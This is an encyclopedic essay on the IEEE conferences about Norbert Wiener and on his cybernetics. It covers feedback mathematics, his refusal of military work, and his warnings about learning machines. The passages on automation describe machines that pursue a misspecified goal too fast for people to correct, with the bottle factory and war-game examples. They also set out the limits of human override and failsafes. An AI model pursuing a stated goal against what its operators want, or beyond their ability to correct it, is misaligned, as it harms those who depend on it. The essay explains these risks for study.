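# The IEEE conferences on Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century and the legacy of cybernetics

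## Norbert Wiener and the conferences held in his name

Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century (21CW) is a small series of meetings about the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) and what has become of his ideas. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), part of the engineers' association IEEE, has held four meetings, in Boston in 2014, in Melbourne in 2016, online from Chennai in 2021, and at Purdue University in Indiana in 2023. Speakers have included control engineers, sociologists, biographers and media artists, and many talked more about their own work than about Wiener, using him as a starting point.

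### Wiener's work and books

Wiener finished a mathematics degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 to 1960, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener*. Cybernetics grew out of the wartime problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell needs many seconds to climb to a bomber, so the gun has to point at the place where the bomber will be when the shell arrives. Wiener proposed to work on an automatic predictor in a letter to Vannevar Bush, who headed the committee organising American defence research. KubeDojo's online history *The Cybernetics Movement* dates the letter to September 1940. Wiener's method treated the aircraft's track as a series of noisy measurements and looked for the extrapolation with the smallest average squared error. No predictor of this kind went into service, but the work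 led Wiener to observe that pilot and gunner were both watching and correcting their own errors, much as the motors that turned the gun did. The same mathematics seemed to cover them all.

*Cybernetics* (1948) set this out for scientists, with equations. Its subtitle, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, also defines the field. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) presented the argument to readers without the mathematical background. Wiener's editor, Paul Brooks, found that title in the wording of the first chapter, according to Love, Adamson and colleagues in *The Future of Work in the Age of Automation*. *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book from the end of Wiener's life, discusses machines that learn and machines that reproduce alongside religious questions about creators and their creatures. In all three books, Wiener warns about what automatic machinery could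 do to the people around it.

### Negative feedback

The central idea in the books is negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and its goal and uses that measurement to reduce the gap. A thermostat works this way, and so does a helmsman, which is why Wiener derived the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for "steersman". "Negative" refers only to the sign of the correction, which is opposite to that of the error.

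Suppose a ship lies 8 units to the right of its course, and at every step the helmsman corrects a fraction k of whatever error remains. If x(n) is the error after n steps, then

x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n) = (1 − k)·x(n).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks only if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means k must lie between 0 and 2. If the error starts at 8, then with k = 0.5 it falls to 4, 2, 1 and so on towards zero, and with k = 1 it vanishes in a single step. With k = 1.5 the helmsman overshoots every time, but by less and less (8, −4, 2, −1). With k = 2 the ship swings between 8 and −8 forever, and with k = 2.5 the error grows (8, −12, 18, −27).

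In the runaway case, the helmsman steers towards the course each time but ends up further from it, only because the response is too strong. Wiener found the same fault in the body. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he tells how he and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients, when reaching for a pencil, overshoot and then swing back and forth out of control. Rosenblueth answered at once that patients with certain injuries to the cerebellum do.

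Late information does similar damage. If the helmsman acts on the error as it stood one step ago, the rule becomes x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n−1), and the error now settles only for k between 0 and 1. At k = 1, which had cleared the error in one step, the error now repeats the cycle 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 indefinitely. Whether a correction is safe therefore depends on its size and the age of the measurement behind it, as well as its direction.

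A negative k gives positive feedback, in which each step adds to the error. With k = −0.5, the error grows from 8 to 12, 18 and 27 without swinging. People confuse positive and negative feedback in everyday English, and the same confusion appears in the Wiener meetings' own literature. *Extraction by Design* (2025), the editorial to the journal issue built around the Purdue workshop, warns that job insecurity, cheating, concentrated power and other trends may create "a negative feedback cycle". The phrase evidently refers to a spiral that feeds on itself, which Wiener would have called positive feedback.

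### The Macy conferences and the people behind 21CW

Wiener developed many of these ideas with other people. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten meetings in New York between March 1946 and April 1953, two a year at first and then one, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Past Events*. The Macy conferences brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists, including Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and cybernetics took shape as a field there. The organisers of 21CW have used these conferences as a model, most openly at Purdue, where they wanted people from distant disciplines to argue in one room.

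Greg Adamson, an Australian engineer and cyber security specialist who is a past president of SSIT, founded the series. IEEE's (2023) booklet for the Purdue workshop names two other early participants. Heather Love, a literary scholar at the University of Waterloo in Canada, joined in 2014 and helped edit the publications from each of the first three meetings. Iven Mareels, a control engineer whose patents cover the automation of large irrigation systems, has taken part since the beginning. His field is perhaps the closest of the three to Wiener's own. T. V. Gopal, a computer scientist at Anna University, chaired the Chennai meeting. Members of this small group have repeatedly served as chairs, editors and speakers in a series that has reached three continents.

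### Boston, 24–26 June 2014

The first meeting marked 120 years since Wiener's birth and 50 since his death. The call for papers, IEEE's *Understanding technology's future* (2013), invited contributions on current developments of Wiener's research and his foresight about today's technology, as well as reminiscences of his life. Suggested topics included Brownian motion, fuzzy sets, cyber warfare, robots and the future of work, and science fiction as social commentary. Ten organisations sponsored or supported the event, including the IEEE Control Systems Society, the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, the American Society for Cybernetics and the Computer Society of India.

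The conference had an ordinary academic format, with peer-reviewed papers, student prizes and a separate stream in which working engineers could report on their practice without peer review. The organisers planned a doctoral symposium and a tour of MIT for the day before. When the call reached a mailing list of computing historians, Deborah Douglas, a curator at the MIT Museum, replied that she was about to meet the organisers to discuss a Wiener display and would welcome suggestions.

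The keynote speakers came mostly from outside engineering. Mary Catherine Bateson, a cultural anthropologist, had a family connection to the Macy meetings as the daughter of Mead and Gregory Bateson. Andrew Pickering, a scholar of science and technology studies, proposed a new round of those meetings. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, spoke about surveillance. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who wrote the Wiener biography *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005), discussed his life and warnings. The call had also announced David Mindell, a historian of engineering, but the magazine that published the other keynotes has none by him.

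The guest editorial, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *21CW* (2017), introduces abridged transcripts of the four keynotes along with four papers. The magazine's website dates it 29 June 2017, but the issue is from September 2015. The contents page of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) lists the same articles, and the printed version of the keynote by Conway and Siegelman (2015) has the September 2015 date on its pages. The Boston articles therefore appeared ten months before the Melbourne meeting, although the website's date would place them after it.

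### Melbourne, 13–15 July 2016

The second meeting had the theme "Thinking Machines in the Physical World". Adamson chaired it, and the University of Melbourne and IEEE sponsored it. The university's announcement, *Thinking machines in the physical world*, opened with questions for a general audience, such as whether driverless cars can make ethical decisions and whether technologists should warn communities about the coming effects of their technologies. Only the question about warnings was recognisably Wiener's. Adamson was optimistic in the announcement, saying that with so much data and computing power, "anything is possible".

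The event notice from Science, Technology and the Future, a local discussion group, names five keynote speakers:

- Brian Anderson, an engineer at the Australian National University
- James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies
- Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, of the University of Texas at Dallas, who applies machine learning to data from cancer tumours
- Judy Wajcman, a sociologist at the London School of Economics who studies technology and time
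- Juerg von Kaenel, of IBM Research, who worked on the company's Watson system

The conference focused less on Wiener himself than the Boston one had, and more on machine intelligence, which was drawing fresh attention at the time. None of the keynote speakers was a biographer, and the notice included questions about what "smart computers" would make possible and how they would affect jobs around the world. The magazine followed up with a second special issue in June 2017. Wajcman, Love and the technology scholar Katina Michael wrote its editorial, "Speaking out against socially destructive technologies", whose title returned the emphasis to Wiener as a critic.

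### Chennai, 22–25 July 2021

SSIT first scheduled the third meeting for 23–26 July 2020, according to IEEE SSIT's *Call for Expressions of Interest to Host SSIT Conferences*. It took place a year late, though much of its paperwork kept the label 21CW2020. In early 2021 the organisers still expected people to gather at Anna University, whose engineering college was celebrating 225 years, with online attendance as an extra. But the conference ran online, and Schneier, who announced that he would speak again, described it in *Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century* as a virtual conference. Gopal was conference chair, Adamson was programme chair, and Love handled publications, according to the committee list in IEEE SSIT's *21CW2020*.

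The theme of the third conference, "Being Human in a Global Village", borrowed a phrase from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, whom, according to the organisers, Wiener deeply influenced. IEEE SSIT's event page, *IEEE 3rd Conference on Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century*, lists three subjects: the state of the technologies Wiener began, their social impact, and Wiener's engagement and travels in India in the 1950s.

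India had been part of the series from the start. The Boston call had asked for papers on Wiener's work in India and China, and SSIT ran satellite activities in India in 2014, 2016 and 2018. Wiener himself had taught at the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta in the mid-1950s. The 2021 programme includes a special session, "Norbert Wiener in India", with four speakers: Raghu Krishnapuram from a robotics and AI centre, the microbiologist Dipshikha Chakravortty, Swagatam Das of the Indian Statistical Institute, and M. G. P. L. Narayana, a former chief scientist of Tata Consultancy Services (IEEE SSIT, 2021). Judging by their fields, they may have spoken as much about current Indian science as about Wiener's time in India. Love dealt more directly with the history in a half-hour talk on Wiener's Indian connections as they appear in the archive. Narayana Murthy, co-founder of the software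 company Infosys, opened the conference by asking what young Indians can learn from Wiener.

The organisers built a very wide programme around this theme. K. S. Narendra of Yale, an authority on adaptive control, gave the opening keynote on whether brains or machines will be in control. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, spoke at the closing ceremony on "ethics washing" in AI, which means talking about ethics instead of acting on it. Between these talks, the programme covered renewable energy, cybercrime in Asia and brain–machine interfaces. It also included a panel on healthcare in 2030, four special sessions (one on the visual arts, another on internet governance) and paper slots numbered up to 22. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, was a technical sponsor.

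A few speakers focused on Wiener. Adamson discussed his research method. Paul Pangaro, of Carnegie Mellon University, started from the title of Wiener's second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His abstract for *Wiener + Macy Meetings + AI = Piloting a New Course* points out that the book's title page originally stressed the first "Human", an emphasis that people who quote the title nearly always drop.

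### Purdue, 18 May 2023

For the fourth meeting, the organisers (Adamson, Love, Mareels, Brent Jesiek and Michael Rigby) dropped the open call and invited thirteen speakers to a one-day workshop on "The Future of Work in the Age of Automation", held just before SSIT's larger ETHICS 2023 conference. They had also considered Wiener's early work on the environmental crisis and his interest in assistive medical technology as themes, but chose the future of work because it seemed the most urgent.

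Each of the four sessions began with three or four talks of about five minutes, which the organisers intended as provocations, and spent most of its roughly 75 minutes on moderated discussion. There were no keynotes. Topics of the talks included gig work, the management of large projects under a universal basic income, and the place of failure in creative work. Beforehand, everyone read extracts from Wiener, newspaper articles on robots and jobs, and the opening of *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about an automated society. The organisers regarded the discussions as the real substance of the day, so they used notetakers and recording devices and promised to turn the discussions into a published text.

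To keep the promise, speakers who wanted to take part met online three times in June 2023, then drafted and revised the article through the following academic year. *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* accepted it on 3 October 2024. The article, by Love and colleagues, has 23 authors, with the thirteen speakers listed first. It became the central piece of the journal's December 2025 special issue, which *Extraction by Design* introduces. The Boston, Melbourne and Chennai meetings each have a conventional volume of proceedings in IEEE's online library. All that survives of the Purdue meeting is this collective article, which is arranged by theme and often doesn't show which speaker said what.

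### After 2023

It is less clear whether a fifth meeting has taken place. An online conference calendar lists one for 25–29 May 2025, naming SSIT and the American Society for Cybernetics as sponsors and 15 August 2024 as the deadline for draft papers. The listing gives no venue, chair or programme, and neither society confirms that the event took place.

The most informative document is the November 2024 newsletter, in which IEEE SSIT (2024) described the series, listed Boston, Melbourne and Chennai, and invited offers to host a meeting in 2027. It did not mention a 2025 conference, although the supposed deadline for papers had passed and the supposed conference was six months away. It also left out Purdue, so an omission from the list is weak evidence by itself. But a society with a five-day conference coming up in May would be very unlikely to leave it out of a paragraph meant to recruit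 hosts for the next one.

The other society's records also show no sign of the event. Its list of past conferences includes the Boston meeting as one it co-sponsored, but the list ends in June 2024, too early to show whether this event took place. The society's later announcements, on the page for *What is a Laboratory, that Cybernetics need escape it?*, include talks and conversations in January, March and April 2025 but nothing for the last week of May. SSIT's conference news for 2025 covers its ETHICS and ISTAS meetings but no Wiener conference. Most likely someone proposed the event, or entered it in the calendar early, and it never happened.

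Nothing confirms a meeting in 2026 either. The American Society for Cybernetics announced a 2026 conference in Ouro Preto, Brazil, on a different theme. IEEE SSIT's news through November 2026 includes a distinguished service award presented to Adamson on 5 November and lists Love as the society's vice president for conferences, but it does not mention a Wiener meeting. 21CW is not among the six conference series in the menu on IEEE SSIT's website. The invitation to host in 2027 is the last definite sign of a plan to continue, and SSIT has not announced a host.

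## Wiener as a source of warnings for engineers

Speakers from Boston to Purdue treated Wiener as someone who saw the dangers of automatic machinery early and whose warnings engineers should act on. People outside the series read him the same way. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Bynum credits him with realising that feedback systems joined to electronic computers would have enormous social and ethical implications.

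Wiener warned of two dangers. In 1947 he feared that people with bad purposes would get weapons that worked. By 1960 he also feared that people with ordinary purposes would give machines the wrong instructions and the machines would carry them out. An engineer can refuse to help build a missile, but refusing doesn't help a factory owner who has already given a machine the wrong goal.

### The refusal of 1947

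A researcher working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee during the war. Wiener declined, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, in January 1947. Scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that doing so was innocent. He wrote that the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it. He thought a guided missile could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give American civilians no protection. He also believed that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use it.

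Although Wiener was withholding a paper himself, he attacked military secrecy in the same letter. He thought that continuing wartime restrictions on scientific exchange in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He reconciled the two positions by claiming a say in any censorship: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

Wiener knew that his refusal would stop nothing, because the paper belonged to the government and the company could get it with enough effort. He could therefore protest only "pro forma", but the refusal let him raise the question in public. In *Pure Science*, published within months in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and conceded that critics with lower moral standards had been arguing more consistently than Wiener.

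Later admirers have overstated what the letter says. Wiener wrote that other scientists should know of it so that they could make "their own independent decisions", but Conway and Siegelman, in the version of their Boston keynote printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, say he urged them to join him. Accounts of what he gave up also differ. Arthur Winston, a past president of IEEE who chaired the technical programme in Boston, recalled that Wiener refused all government-funded projects from then on. The editorial for the Melbourne issue, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), mentions grants from the Department of Defense in particular. The letter commits him only to withholding future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists", though his later conduct may well have gone further.

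Wiener's refusal of military funding seems to have hurt him professionally. In the editorial, Katina Michael, Love and Wajcman cite the historian Ronald Kline, who found that American cybernetics settled in two laboratories with military funding in the 1950s. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner rather than Wiener to head its new cybernetics research unit. If Winston remembered correctly that contracts covered half the cost of running MIT, Wiener was turning down the kind of money his own university depended on.

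### Machines that learn faster than people can respond

In a passage of *Cybernetics* since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that a fast computer could serve as the central nervous system of an automatic plant. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would supply its inputs, and its outputs would drive motors. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago on how such machines might go wrong, and *Science* printed it the following May.

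He began by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Those who believed this tended to conclude that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, answered with the example of a program for playing checkers (draughts), developed at IBM. A simple program of this kind gives each possible move a score,

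score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃ + …,

where each f measures a feature of the position, such as the pieces gained or their freedom to move, and each w is the weight that the programmer has attached to it. The program then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to go through the record of past games, and looks for the weights that best separate the games it won from those it lost. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener reported, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen the features but not the weights that did the winning.

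Wiener granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. An operator with a working off switch is in the same condition if he does not learn in time that he should use it. This is another case of late information, but here the delay is in the operator's understanding.

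### How a machine can work perfectly and still do harm

Wiener's clearest example is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a mountain of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose each bottle costs 1 to make and sells for 3, and customers will take at most 100 bottles a month. If the factory makes q bottles, the owner's monthly profit is

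P(q) = 3·min(q, 100) − q,

but the machine's instruction is simply to make q as large as possible.

| Bottles made in a month | Bottles sold | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | −100 |

Up to 100 bottles a month, profit rises with output, so an owner who tests the machine in a small plant finds nothing wrong with it. Then the machine learns to run the plant faster and passes 100. No part of it has failed, and it is still improving by the measure in its program, but each extra bottle now loses money. At 400 bottles a month the owner loses 100 a month, and if his accounts take six months to show it, he has lost 600 before he intervenes. A more capable machine would have lost him more in that time, while one that never got past 80 bottles would have kept earning him 160 a month with the same bad instruction.

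Wiener drew this last conclusion himself in *God & Golem, Inc.*, where he observed that human impotence had so far shielded people from the full effects of human folly. His best-known illustration, in the same book, is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200, and they receive it as a payment from the factory where their son has just died in the machinery. They had not thought to add that their son should live. Wiener expected automated machines to carry out instructions just as literally, above all when the machines learn.

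Wiener was thinking mainly of nuclear war. A machine that decides when to launch cannot learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and someone has to define what counts as winning. If that definition leaves out national survival, the machine may find a policy that wins by that definition but destroys the country. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that such passages overlap strongly with later arguments about risk from AI.

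The argument holds only if three things are true: the stated goal differs from what people want, the machine is capable enough to reach situations where the difference matters, and people cannot correct it in time. Most of Wiener's practical advice concerns the third. He wrote that people usually get what they want by checking intermediate results and turning back, so that "the feedback goes through us". He would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He had less faith in failsafe devices, because they do little against a danger that nobody has yet recognised. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because the engineer already knows about explosions.

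Wiener doubted that anyone could write down the goal for some tasks. His example was machine translation, since he knew of no formal rules for what makes a translation good. His best hope was a mixed system in which an expert human translator would act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does.

Wiener says a system learns when it adjusts its way of working to do better by some criterion of merit. Nothing in that definition makes the owner's unstated wishes part of the criterion, however well the machine can describe them, so someone has to add them. This suggests an answer to the objection that a really intelligent machine would understand what its owner meant, since the machine could understand those wishes without acting on them.

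Wiener's second argument, about slavery, is weaker. He wrote that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. Clever Greek slaves, he thought, must often have dominated their Roman owners. But the bottle factory ruins its owner by following instructions, and it has no interests of its own, as a Greek slave did before any Roman bought him.

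Wiener also saw danger in the people who use machines. He wrote scornfully of "gadget worshipers", who admire a machine partly because it relieves them of responsibility. They can leave a dangerous decision to a device that they do not fully understand but that looks objective. He compared them to shipwrecked men drawing lots to decide whom to eat, and expected the official who pushes the button in the last atomic war to soothe his conscience in the same way.

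### The warnings at the meetings

Conway and Siegelman gave the fullest version of this reading in Boston. They said that present-day robots have exactly the capacities for learning and self-programming that worried Wiener most, and that he would be "at swords' points" with every military over intelligent cyberwarfare systems prone to tragic errors. They also thought his forecast of unemployment was coming true. They reported that Wiener saw greater moral and social responsibility among scientists and engineers as the only solution.

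This is a fair account of Wiener in 1947, but it leaves out much of what he wrote about control in the 1960s. The keynote also distorts one quotation. According to Conway and Siegelman, Wiener warned that without perfect programming and tireless oversight, technology would become a two-edged sword that "sooner or later" will "cut you deep". In *God & Golem, Inc.*, the two-edged sword is sorcery, Wiener's name for the use of great powers for base purposes. It cuts the master who wants servants that never answer back, and better programming would not remove that danger.

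Schneier's keynote has a much looser connection with Wiener. *Ubiquitous Surveillance and Security* (Schneier, 2015) discusses the American government's defence that it had collected "only metadata" about telephone calls, meaning the numbers, times and durations. Schneier asks the reader to imagine hiring a detective. One who eavesdrops brings back conversations, while one who carries out surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, all of which is metadata. In a Stanford experiment on the telephone records of about 500 volunteers, one person contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop within three weeks, from which Schneier infers that this person was growing marijuana at home. The argument is good, but the text on the IEEE SSIT website is adapted from Schneier's book *Data and Goliath* and never mentions Wiener.

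Winston could not travel to Melbourne in 2016, so he sent an address, most of it affectionate stories about Wiener's absent-mindedness. Towards the end, he said that people could set robots to fight other people, and that machines might eventually be smart enough to make war on humans on their own. He quoted a US Army roboticist who saw no reason why a crewed vehicle should be the first to meet an enemy. Winston concluded that "Machines have to be controlled", but did not explain how.

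Two papers from the Chennai meeting, both in the contents list of IEEE (2021), concern subjects Wiener warned about. The title of Avery Slater's "The Golem and the Game of Automation" joins two themes of Wiener's last book, the artificial servant and the machine that plays to win. "The Problem of Moral Agency in Artificial Intelligence", by Riya Manna and Rajakishore Nath, concerns a problem that Wiener approached by considering people who would like to shift blame onto a machine.

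According to the abstract in the IEEE workshop booklet, Love's 2023 talk at Purdue drew on Wiener's papers at MIT, published and unpublished, for examples of how he answered requests he thought unethical or irresponsible, including requests to help build machines that would put people out of work. She compared these with the dilemmas technology developers face today and asked the participants what they would take from them for their own fields. This is probably the most useful approach to reading Wiener as a source of warnings, because it relies on a record of how he answered requests, not on guesses about what he would think now.

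### The wartime origins of cybernetics

Wiener began developing cybernetics while working on ways to shoot down aeroplanes, which complicates taking him as a moral guide. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argued in a 1994 article that cybernetics still reflects its wartime view of the enemy. He repeated the argument in an interview with the magazine editor Sina Najafi, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003).

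Galison starts with the gunners, who could not see or question the enemy pilot and had only the plane's track to go by. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane as a single self-correcting machine. His predictor did not distinguish between swerves caused by the pilot, a design fault or a gust of wind. It started each run with no data and built up a record of that one pilot's habits, which turned out to be little use for predicting another pilot. Officials who saw the predictor found it uncanny, but it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and a shell could take twenty seconds to reach the plane.

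Wiener had described pilot and gunner in the same terms, and he extended the description to human purpose in general. In a 1943 paper, he and his colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition covered nearly everything, including a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. According to Galison, the view of the enemy as a machine had by then become a view of everyone. He warns that people who adopt cybernetics as a model of what humans are get "a lot more with it", because it developed within a military way of organising things.

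Galison qualifies this argument. He points out that Gregory Bateson was not trying to kill anybody with torpedoes when he applied feedback to society. Galison rejects both the idea that people can completely separate a concept from its history and the idea that its history condemns every later use.

Adamson took up a version of the charge in 2014, the year of the Boston meeting. In the abstract of *Norbert Wiener on Technology and Society*, he says he will examine the notion that Wiener's work was "anti-humanistic and militaristic", along with Wiener's views on the environment, development and discrimination. He gives no verdict there, but those subjects suggest the obvious reply, that Wiener spent his later years opposing military work and writing about human welfare.

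That reply answers the charge that Wiener was a militarist, but not Galison's point, which is about concepts. A better answer is in the later texts, where Wiener uses the same picture of people and machines in one control loop to argue that people must keep their place in it. To do so he had to go beyond the 1943 definition of purpose as only what an observer can infer from behaviour. By that definition, a factory pouring out bottles has the purpose of making bottles, and it is hard to say what has gone wrong. To warn about the gap between what the owner asked for and what he wanted, Wiener had to give human purposes a status independent of observed behaviour, and in 1964 he wrote that any sensible man would consider them paramount. Galison's criticism therefore counts more against early cybernetics than against Wiener's warnings.

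### Military work and ethics washing at the Chennai meeting

The conference series has not followed Wiener's example very closely. One of the four keynotes in the 2021 proceedings, by Katina Michael, is on ADAPTER, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Four years earlier, Michael had co-written the editorial that held up Wiener's refusal of military work as a model for ethical engagement. In the same volume, Manabrata Guha and Jai Galliott propose "leveraging" Wiener's paradigm in the subtitle of their paper "The Teleological Battlespace". The volume also has a technical paper on "smart crowd surveillance", six years after the society's magazine printed Schneier's warning.

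Michael's title suggests a possible defence. She applied the ELSI approach, which examines a project's ethical, legal and social implications while it is under way. Somebody inside a project can change its design, and Wiener admitted that his refusal changed nothing about the missile. But he also thought that people who hand over knowledge lose control of what others do with it, and an ethics review does not restore that control. Guha and Galliott's subject is harder to reconcile with the 1947 letter. The organisers evidently did not treat the letter as a rule, or they would have rejected the paper.

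On the day of Michael's keynote, Vardi closed the meeting with his talk "Ethics Washing in AI". In the abstract for a talk of the same title that March, Vardi (2021) gives the example of a company that promotes "AI for good" while selling surveillance technology. The Melbourne editorial had already made a similar complaint about Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, which formed a partnership to deal with the ethics of AI but kept its membership and activities obscure.

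Vardi mainly argues that ethics is too narrow an approach to the problem. *Ethics Washing in AI* (Vardi, 2022), the slides from a later delivery of the talk, compares the problem with road safety. Motor vehicles killed a great many Americans, and the remedies were mirrors, airbags, crosswalks, traffic lights and drink-driving laws; nobody proposed ethics training for drivers. Vardi asks whether an "ethics boot-camp" would make Google's founders give up targeted advertising. He wants ethics to inform public policy, but ethics, unlike law, has no institutions behind it. On another slide, he describes an imaginary dog called Fluffy, trained to detect which prisoners will reoffend and tested for accuracy. He asks whether anyone would let Fluffy decide on parole, which Wiener's gadget worshipers would presumably have allowed.

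According to IEEE.tv's *Moshe Vardi*, SSIT gave Vardi its 2021 Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility, although he doubts that personal responsibility can do what Conway and Siegelman ask of it. He does not dismiss it altogether. In *How to Be an Ethical Computer Scientist*, he holds that only people can be expected to act ethically, since profits drive corporations and machines are just machines. His case for law over conscience is convincing against a company selling surveillance tools, but it is less help with the request that Wiener received in 1947. That request concerned a government missile project, and Wiener refused because of what the government had already done with the bomb.

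## Wiener as a way of seeing systems and as a source of methods

An engineer can act on Wiener's warnings without learning any cybernetics. Other contributors to the meetings cared most about the cybernetics itself. Bateson, Pickering and Pangaro wanted its worldview, in which people are part of the systems they try to control. Most of those who published at Melbourne wanted the mathematics, which they were already using.

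### Bateson on whole systems

As a child, Mary Catherine Bateson knew Wiener as a strange-looking man who appeared without warning at the summer house of a Macy Foundation vice-president, talked about some new idea and left. In her Boston keynote, *Norbert Wiener: Odd Man Ahead*, she argued that people had kept the gadgets that came out of cybernetics and dropped its account of how systems work. She called that account a new ontology, a basic view of what the world consists of. What remained of it, she said, was systems theory, now found mainly in business schools and family therapy.

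Her main example was the climate. Bateson had served on an advisory board of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where scientists built on cybernetics to study the Earth as a single system. They use the idea of homeostasis, the process that keeps a living body's temperature roughly steady. Bateson wanted everyone to see that stability comes from constant self-correction, which can fail. A cyclist stays upright by steering all the time, and falls if the handlebars lock. She saw current climate policy as a "patchwork of engineering proposals" for a problem that people could solve only by changing how they behave and deal with one another.

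This example also counts against Bateson. Atmospheric scientists had kept the understanding of whole systems that she thought lost, and governments still could not agree on what to do. Two governments can agree on how the climate works and still each want the other to pay, so their failure to agree on action need not come from the lack of shared comprehension that Bateson blamed.

### Pickering on unknowability

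Pickering argues in *The Next Macy Conference* (2017) that the Macy conferences were more radical than the common kind of collaboration, in which experts from different fields pool their knowledge on a problem and go home unchanged. The engineers, anthropologists and mathematicians at the conferences thought they were all doing the same sort of thing, and that it set them apart from their mainstream colleagues. He attributes this to a shared view of what the world is like and how to act in it. He says the descendants of cybernetics are doing well in robotics, psychiatry, design and other fields, but have lost touch with one another since that view faded.

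Pickering proposed a new series of Macy conferences to bring them together around unknowability. The cybernetician Stafford Beer had written about "exceedingly complex systems", which nobody can fully understand, partly because they keep turning into something new. People who think the world is knowable try to command it, which Pickering thought was working less and less well. His examples were global warming and the insurgencies in the Islamic world. Those who accept that a system is unknowable have to try something, see what happens and adapt. He wanted this outlook to stand beside ordinary science, so that people could approach a problem in two ways.

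Pickering chose unknowability as his theme, though he grants that cyberneticians gave several other accounts of what united them, such as feedback, the flow of information, or systems that include their observer. Unknowability fits negative feedback rather well. A helmsman needs no theory of winds and currents, because whatever pushes the ship off course shows up as an error, which he corrects. But he still needs some knowledge of the system. He has to know how old his information is, because late information makes a strong correction unsafe.

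*Cybernetics and Contemporary Philosophies of Technology* (Arnold, Siemers and Adamson, 2014), another contribution to the Boston meeting, offers a more ordinary explanation for the decline. It argues that cybernetics never found an institutional home from which it could reach the established disciplines. If this is right, a new shared worldview would also need departments, posts and money. Pickering partly concedes this when he says that joining him might not be a great career move.

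### Hill on uncertainty

In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), the journalist Doug Hill finds a similar outlook throughout Wiener's life. At ten, Wiener wrote a paper called "The Theory of Ignorance", on the impossibility of being certain of anything. In his early twenties he published an attack on the central argument of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to put mathematics on secure logical foundations. Wiener later noted with pleasure that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems supported his view.

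The "counter-tradition" in Hill's title is the philosopher Langdon Winner's term for thinkers who hold that people will never master nature or events. Hill traces the tradition back to the Athenian poet Solon. Mastery fails because things are connected, so each action sets off others that nobody chose. The "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share averages fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, reminded Hill of Wiener. Observers later blamed a chain reaction among trading programs.

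Hill's advice that engineers act with caution and humility is sound but vague, and it covers two kinds of uncertainty. In a passage Hill quotes from the autobiography, Wiener says that a physicist has to work with many possible universes, each with a probability assigned in advance. This is impossible for Beer's systems, because they keep producing possibilities that nobody had listed. The designers of a trading program could handle Wiener's kind of uncertainty by estimating how likely a crash is, but for Beer's kind they would need a rule that halts trading after a fall of a certain size, whatever caused it.

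### Pangaro and the #NewMacy meetings

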